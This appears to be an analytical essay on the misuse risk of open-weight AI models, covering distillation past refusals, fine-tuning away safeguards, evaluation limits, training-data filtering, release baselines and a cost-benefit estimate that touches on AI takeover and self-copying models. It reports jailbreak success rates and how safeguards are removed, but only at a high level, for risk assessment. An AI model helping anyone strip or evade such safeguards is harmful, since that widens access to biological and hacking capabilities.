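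Even if refusals held K3 back, other developers can avoid this limit by training on the task directly. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answer, and software can check whether an exploit works. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits only weeks after K3 failed to, although nobody has shown how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from another company's model. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that a frontier model's safeguards do not fully prevent its outputs from making an open model more capable of harm.

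The protection is weaker still when the teacher model has open weights. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, R1 without external filters gave unsafe answers to 25% of harmful questions, and to 86% when the testers added instructions designed to defeat its refusals. Anyone distilling such a model can tamper with it first, and no company can close their account. A hosted model's refusals may therefore delay the first open model with a dangerous skill, but can do little to stop people from distilling that skill into smaller models afterwards.

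## How to show that open models have not reached a dangerous level

One success is enough to prove that a model can do something harmful, but a failure proves much less because the model might succeed with a better prompt, better tools or more attempts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) asks how anyone can tell when an open release is too risky if evaluations are better at raising alarms than at providing assurance. OpenAI made a serious attempt to provide that assurance for one model in 2025, but newer open models and better tools have since made some of its findings outdated.

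### How much a failure tells us

The weight of a failed test depends on how likely the test was to detect the capability. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and let *d* be the chance that the test would reveal it. If the test never gives a false alarm, the probability that a model has the capability despite failing is:

π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

For a model that seemed as likely as not to have it (π = 50%), this gives:

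| Chance that the test would reveal the capability | Probability that the model has it despite failing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 44% |

A weak test therefore hardly changes the estimate. More attempts help, but many are needed when successes are rare. If attempts are independent, ruling out a success rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence takes about 3/*p* failures in a row, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300. AISI ran each model ten times on its simulated company network, which is far too few to rule out a 1% rate.

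### Five conditions for a sound negative finding

A convincing negative finding needs all of the following:

1. The task is close to the actual harm.
2. Safeguards don't stop the model from trying.
3. The testers work as hard as a serious attacker would to get the best out of the model.
4. Human scores on the same task show what the model's score means.
5. The model falls short by enough that later improvements are unlikely to close the gap.

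Tests that closely resemble the real harm are hardest to run in biology, where testers have to use harmless substitutes, often multiple-choice questions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on one widely used test of weapons-related knowledge, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options, so a model could look dangerous just by being good at exams. A low score isn't very reassuring either. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, cautions that its biology tests don't cover every ability that could help in real use.

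Refusals can make a capable model look incapable. The Next Web reports that the non-profit SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. Outside testers of a hosted model need the developer's help to avoid refusals. For example, OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Testers of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards without anyone's permission, though they often leave them in place.

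Even trivial choices in testing can affect how much ability a model shows. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on maths without an instruction that its developer had supplied. The instruction only told the model how to lay out its answer and to state its confidence. An attacker has months to discover improvements like this, whereas SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access.

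The human baseline also has to match the type of attacker. OpenAI compares its models with biologists with doctorates, which helps show whether a model could replace an expert adviser. But a model that scores well below experts could still be very useful to a novice who would score close to zero alone.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Most developers who test an open model before release test the version they are about to publish. In August 2025, OpenAI also tested copies of gpt-oss-120b that it had trained to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

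On one biology test, which required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused every question. The retrained copy beat the expert baseline of about 20%, so testing only the released model would have missed this ability.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained copy with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with three open models that they had not retrained. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

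| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 1 point higher | about the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | lower | slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers | lower | no clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experiments | lower | clearly higher |
| Average of four outside tests, run with SecureBio | about the same | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 |

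The retrained model still scored below the human expert baseline of 54% at finding errors in protocols. It was therefore about as capable as o3 or slightly less, and at most slightly more capable than the other open models.

Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and the extra training made little difference. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3 on hacking, so their study doesn't show how it ranked among open models.

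OpenAI also asked outsiders to examine its method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology but did not share them. Without them, readers can check that gpt-oss was no better than o3 on most tests, but they can't check that o3 was safely below the dangerous level.

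Test scores suggest that o3 was not far below a dangerous level. According to METR, o3 beat the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests; the exception was the test on protocol errors. *RefusalBench* (2026) cites a virology test on which o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in their own specialities. These scores don't prove that o3 could help a novice make a weapon.

Retraining only gpt-oss gave it an advantage over rival open models, which makes the claim that it added little to what they could already do more convincing. But the broader claim that no open model was dangerous becomes less convincing, because nobody had retrained DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 to the same extent. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what those models could do at their worst.

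### Why a negative finding ages

The most obvious reason is that developers publish better models. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which came out roughly eight months after o3. The comparison with o3 is therefore weak evidence about the best open models of 2026. The independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5 described earlier found it weak at exploiting software flaws, but about seven months after Kimi K2.5's release, GLM-5.3 was writing complete exploits.

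A model can also become more useful without any change to its weights. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss mostly failed at hacking because of general problems, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up too soon. They had used a fairly basic scaffold (the software around the model), and a better one can handle some of these problems. AISLE's scaffold later helped the same gpt-oss-120b find the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw in every run. OpenAI had not tested that task, so the two results don't conflict, but a reader of the 2025 hacking scores would probably not have expected AISLE's result.

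More computing time can help too. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not. In biology, however, asking the model the same question many times and taking its most common answer brought no improvement.

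Further training is the third source of improvement, and the hardest to anticipate. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed, or cases where someone else improves the model first. METR gives the example of a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the retrained model. An attacker could then use it without paying for the training.

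These gains can combine. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task 20% of the time, and its developer treats 50% as the threshold. The odds of success are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If a better scaffold later triples the odds and further training doubles them, the new odds and success rate are:

0.25 × 3 × 2 = 1.5

1.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 60%

These invented numbers illustrate how a model that is below the threshold on release day could later cross it. The developer of a hosted model can test it again each year and add safeguards if the result changes. The developer of an open-weight model can use later tests only to warn defenders, so it has to allow for future improvements before publishing the weights.

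### Biology tests of newer open models

CAISI's biology results for GLM-5.2 show that it has weaker safeguards than the US models, but they don't show that it knows dangerous biology. CAISI asked the model sensitive questions and recorded whether it answered and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the US models and less often than the other Chinese ones. But the benchmark "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a detailed wrong answer could score highly. CAISI also left the model's built-in safeguards in place, so the results don't show how often a copy with those safeguards removed would answer.

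CAISI measured general scientific knowledge using graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. A large gap between them in textbook biology is therefore unlikely, but the scores are only weak evidence about practical work.

SaferAI's evaluation gives more direct evidence. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, and it refused none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a similar result from RAND's tests of several open models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says the open models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap.

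If open models are nearly as capable as hosted ones, developers' risk assessments of hosted models suggest how dangerous open models may be. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 has the same classification, and that Anthropic applied protections equivalent to ASL-3 to Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic judged Opus 4.8 below its separate threshold for helping experts develop new ones. Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level for biological weapons but above its alert threshold. An open model a few months behind these may well have reached the level at which OpenAI and Anthropic add strong safeguards to their own models.

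However, these classifications are often precautionary, as with Claude Opus 4. The largest laboratory trial did not detect an effect of mid-2025 models on how often novices completed the core tasks, though it could have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The result may also not hold for later models, because a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, suggests that the models helped less partly because some of their advice was wrong. Guerra adds that the risk across the whole process, from getting materials to releasing the agent, is very hard to test.

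### When the model never learned the material

A negative finding is more convincing when there is a reason to expect the model to keep failing. Filtering the training data can provide one, because tampering can't uncover knowledge that the model never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. A list of keywords flagged about 8% of the documents used in the main phase of training. The strictest filter removed every document the list flagged, while a milder version used a small classifier to keep some harmless documents in the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities.

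The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately instead of comparing the options. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtering withstood 10,000 steps of this training, whereas other safeguards usually fail within several hundred. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent from the models rather than hidden in them. But this training took only about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, and a well-funded attacker could continue for much longer.

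Filtering also does little when the information is available elsewhere. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard reduced this problem, but no defence withstood supplied passages combined with further training. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find such a passage could read it themselves, which limits what the model adds. A novice might still need help to understand it.

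OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that a mild filter may achieve nothing. The company roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose data was not reduced this way. This is not very surprising, since half as many copies of a common fact still give a model plenty of chances to learn it. Filtering may be even less effective for models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that such models may retain signals useful for misuse, which a simple analysis can extract.

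### Reached, disputed, not shown and untested

In the table, "reached" means that someone has successfully used an open model for the misuse, either in real life or in a test that closely resembles it. "Disputed" means that informed people draw opposite conclusions from the evidence. "Not shown" means that relevant tests found no success or no clear effect, and "untested" means that no published test closely resembles the misuse.

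| Status | Misuse | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | Fake sexual images, and short videos since 2025 | Thousands of illegal images and videos found by analysts |
| Reached | Spam, simple scam messages and mass-produced articles | Small models matched human writers in a persuasion experiment; CopyCop probably used Llama 3 8B |
| Reached by large models | Writing exploits and attacking weakly defended networks | GLM-5.3's exploits; Kimi K3's one complete simulated attack in ten runs |
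| Disputed | Running a novice's hacking campaign with an older open model | Uren thinks they are good enough; nobody has tested them on the same targets |
| Disputed | Helping novices plan biological attacks | Open models are close to hosted ones that developers treat as potentially dangerous, but planning is only one step |
| Not shown | Getting novices through the laboratory work | No detectable effect in the largest trial, which used hosted models |
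| Not shown | Building exploits with a model that fits on a home computer | No published success; older small models failed Forescout's tests |
| Untested | Helping trained biologists with laboratory work | No published trial with any model |
| Untested | Running weeks-long scams or live calls with a small model | Experiments cover only emails and short chats |

The table has no row for misuses that testers have ruled out, because none of this evidence meets all five conditions for the open models now available. The strongest candidate would be a small, general-purpose model guiding a novice through laboratory work, where even much stronger models produced no clear improvement. Testing the strongest models this way can also provide evidence about hundreds of older and smaller ones, except any small model trained specifically for the task.

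*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, an October 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur.

Committing to predictions before an attack makes it harder for people to explain it afterwards to fit their existing views. However, predictions about how an attack will happen can mostly be tested only after an attack, so a year without one would not show that open models are safe.

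## Existing models as the yardstick for new releases

A developer that can't prove its model is harmless can instead try to show that the model adds little to what attackers already have. This makes sense if people can already download an equally capable model, because withholding another one gives up its benefits and prevents almost no harm. But the result depends heavily on which models the developer chooses for the comparison, and this approach puts no limit on the total risk after many such releases.

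### OpenAI's reasons for releasing gpt-oss

For gpt-oss, OpenAI gave more weight than in its earlier releases to what the model would add to existing technology. Wallace and colleagues explain that this mattered more because a developer can do very little about an open-weight model after publishing it. They concluded from the tests described in the previous section that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

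OpenAI also had a reason that didn't depend on rival open models. The retrained gpt-oss was no more capable overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. Wallace and colleagues warn developers not to rely on comparisons alone, because a series of open releases could reach High without any one of them being an obvious jump.

Test scores also leave out how easy a model is to run. The larger gpt-oss model has about an eighth as many parameters as Kimi K2, one of the open models in OpenAI's comparison. A small model that matches a large one doesn't raise the best available score, but it makes the same ability available to many more people. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only factor and that ease of running or fine-tuning might matter too.

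### Moonshot's limit on hacking ability

Moonshot AI adopted a looser version of the rule for Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October 2026 (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). According to The Indian Express, the company aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." So it removed hacking-related data from the model's training material and practice tasks, while keeping general coding skills. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier, which may have given Moonshot another reason to be careful.

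Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws:

| Version of K3.1 Pro | Problems solved | Problems not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Without the measures | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| As released | 81.0% | 19.0% |

The measures doubled the share of problems that the model failed, but it still solved four out of five and did better than K3. By its own figures, Moonshot therefore released a downloadable model that is better at hacking than its previous one. This is consistent with its stated aim only because the "absolute frontier" includes closed models. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot places K3.1 Pro below the most advanced closed models at hacking. By that standard, a model could be better at hacking than every other open-weight model and still be acceptable.

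Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that Moonshot's announcement was a launch post rather than a technical report, and that outsiders could not check the scores before the weights came out. Moonshot published the weights in early November, so outsiders can now test the released version. To check how much the measures achieved, they would also need the version without them.

The reduction may not last either. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. K3.1 Pro therefore started with whatever hacking knowledge K3 had. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, got durable results by filtering the data of models they trained from scratch. Someone with suitable data could presumably train some of the missing skill back into K3.1 Pro.

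### Comparisons in safety frameworks and EU rules

In November 2026, Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a more detailed version of the rule in a framework for open-weight developers. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. They would scale scrutiny to how the model compares with the best closed models, from simplified testing for one well below them to the most intensive testing and an outside audit for one that exceeds them.

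Under the framework, developers should also suspend a release if the model crosses a "red line" for a danger such as biological weapons, regardless of how it compares with existing models. Tse and colleagues add that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't control who uses it.

According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of open models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. Under the Code, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This depends on which earlier version is used for comparison. If ten people each make a small change to the previous person's version, the tenth person's responsibility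 could depend on whether regulators compare their version with the ninth or with the original.

### How small steps add up

The same problem affects new releases. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on the invented scale used earlier, and each new release may score up to 5% more than the best model already available. If every developer uses the full allowance, the scores rise as follows:

| Release | Score | Above the previous release | Above the starting point |
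|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 69 | 5% | 16% |
| 5 | 77 | 5% | 28% |
| 9 | 93 | 5% | 55% |
| 10 | 98 | 5% | 63% |

After ten releases, the best open model is 63% above the starting point:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

The third release passes 68, the threshold for one of the misuses in the earlier example, and the ninth passes 90, the threshold for another. Each developer could truthfully say that its model added little, but nobody decided that the public should have a model scoring 98.

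Real open models have improved in larger steps than this. If the ExploitBench scores given earlier are comparable, the best open result more than doubled between GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. Both models were well below the leading closed ones, so neither would have broken Moonshot's rule. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on a hacking test called CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Irregular later found that Kimi K3 was substantially more reliable in long attacks than the open models it had tested before.

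Harm may rise less than ability, because defences can improve in the meantime. A 63% rise in ability over ten years might be tolerable if safer software and better vaccines arrived in time. The same rise within a year would leave hospitals, for example, almost no time to replace vulnerable equipment.

### Limits on the total

As a remedy, regulators or developers could compare every release with the models available on a fixed date, so that in the example no model could score more than 63. This stops the accumulation, but unlike the original rule, it doesn't adjust when a developer ignores it. If someone publishes a model that scores 70, keeping other models at 63 prevents little harm. A limit based on a level of danger, such as OpenAI's High, is easier to justify than one based on a date, though it is hard to test whether a model has reached that level.

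A cumulative limit would allow small increases until they reached an agreed total. If each release went 5% beyond the last and the limit was 25%, the fourth release would be acceptable at 22% above the starting point, but the fifth would exceed the limit at 28%. Its developer could reasonably complain that four competitors had already made the same increase. Somebody would also have to track the total across companies and countries.

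Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release. K3.1 Pro would need retesting because of its extra post-training. This is a sensible way to stop developers from relying on outdated assessments, but it concerns changes to a developer's own model. Ten companies could all test properly and still together produce the 63% rise. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can compound, and they ask developers to review the overall trend periodically, but they don't specify how often to do this or how large an increase would be too much.

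The best approach is probably to compare new models with existing ones while they are far below a dangerous level, and to apply an absolute limit as they get close to it. Comparisons avoid needless restrictions on weak models, but near the dangerous level even a 5% improvement over existing models could make an attack practical.

### Whether closed models belong in the baseline

A new open model looks much safer if the comparison includes closed models. In the earlier example, an open release scoring 70 would be 10 points above the best existing open model and would make the misuse that requires a score of 68 practical for anyone. It would add nothing compared with the closed model, which has safeguards and scores 75. But justifying the release on that basis means assuming that the closed model's safeguards don't work, when the release itself would make them useless for this misuse.

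Government testers compared Kimi K3 with US models whose safeguards they had switched off. Attackers using a hosted service would face those safeguards, so K3's capabilities may have been much closer to what they could get from one than the published scores suggest.

Closed models still belong in the baseline to some extent, because their safeguards often fail, as they did against the Addis Ababa hacker. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss in biology with a version of o3 that did not refuse, which they treated as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from the public version by tricking it or splitting a harmful task into harmless parts. This assumption is cautious for estimating how much danger already exists, but not for judging a new release, because it could overestimate what attackers already have and so make the new model seem to add less than it does.

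A fairer baseline would be what a particular kind of attacker can get from closed models with their safeguards on. Testers could measure this baseline separately for novices and experts, and it would fall as safeguards improved. An open model with the same score would still give attackers an advantage, since no company could ban them or fix the weakness they had used.

Closed models also keep improving, so a rule that only requires open models to stay behind them sets no lasting limit. If open models remain four to seven months behind at hacking, the rule would eventually allow them to have every hacking ability that closed models reach.

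### Greenblatt's estimate and the companies' letter

A developer cannot justify releasing the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold by comparing it with existing ones. They would have to argue that the model's benefits outweigh its harm. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to weigh the benefits and harms of open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that releasing such models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-defended closed models had this ability. He expected no deaths in most years, but possibly an enormous number in a few.

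He based the estimate largely on the chance of another pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thought open models would raise that chance by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year:

30 million × 0.1% = 30,000 deaths a year

30 million × 0.33% ≈ 100,000 deaths a year

Greenblatt's total therefore requires an increase of about 0.3 points rather than 0.1, or some allowance for even deadlier pandemics. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, partly because it depends on how many reasonably competent people would attempt an attack.

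At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and Greenblatt doubts the ordinary benefits of open weights could match that. He still thinks such releases would probably do more good than harm, because open models let researchers outside the big companies study how to control much more powerful AI and make the public more aware of what is coming. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Reducing that danger by one part in 16,000 would save as many lives as a year of open release would take.

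The conclusion depends heavily on that 20%. Someone who put expected deaths at 0.1% of humanity would need open models to reduce the danger by one part in 80 for each year of release, which is a lot to expect from better access for researchers. Greenblatt also accepts that the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models. One critic replied that safety researchers hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with ones of 8 to 32 billion parameters. If that is still true, publishing only small models would preserve most of the research benefit at less risk.

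Greenblatt doesn't campaign for these releases, and he thinks their developers should at least filter out virology data and support screening of DNA orders. He expects open release to become harmful overall once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter emphasise defence instead. According to CBS News, they argue that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. This argument is strong in cybersecurity, where the same skill that finds a flaw can help its owner fix it, but much weaker in biology, because a model that helps a novice grow a virus doesn't also provide a vaccine. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign, and replied days later that open weights were at least as likely to hinder the development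 of safeguards as to help it. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

The letter opposes a ban, and Greenblatt doesn't want people to campaign against releases at this level either. His estimate is more useful for decisions about biology, where a single attack could kill millions, and the companies' argument for decisions about hacking. A developer can act on both by training a model from scratch without virology data and publishing the weights. Security teams would lose very little, since they don't need virology to find flaws in software.
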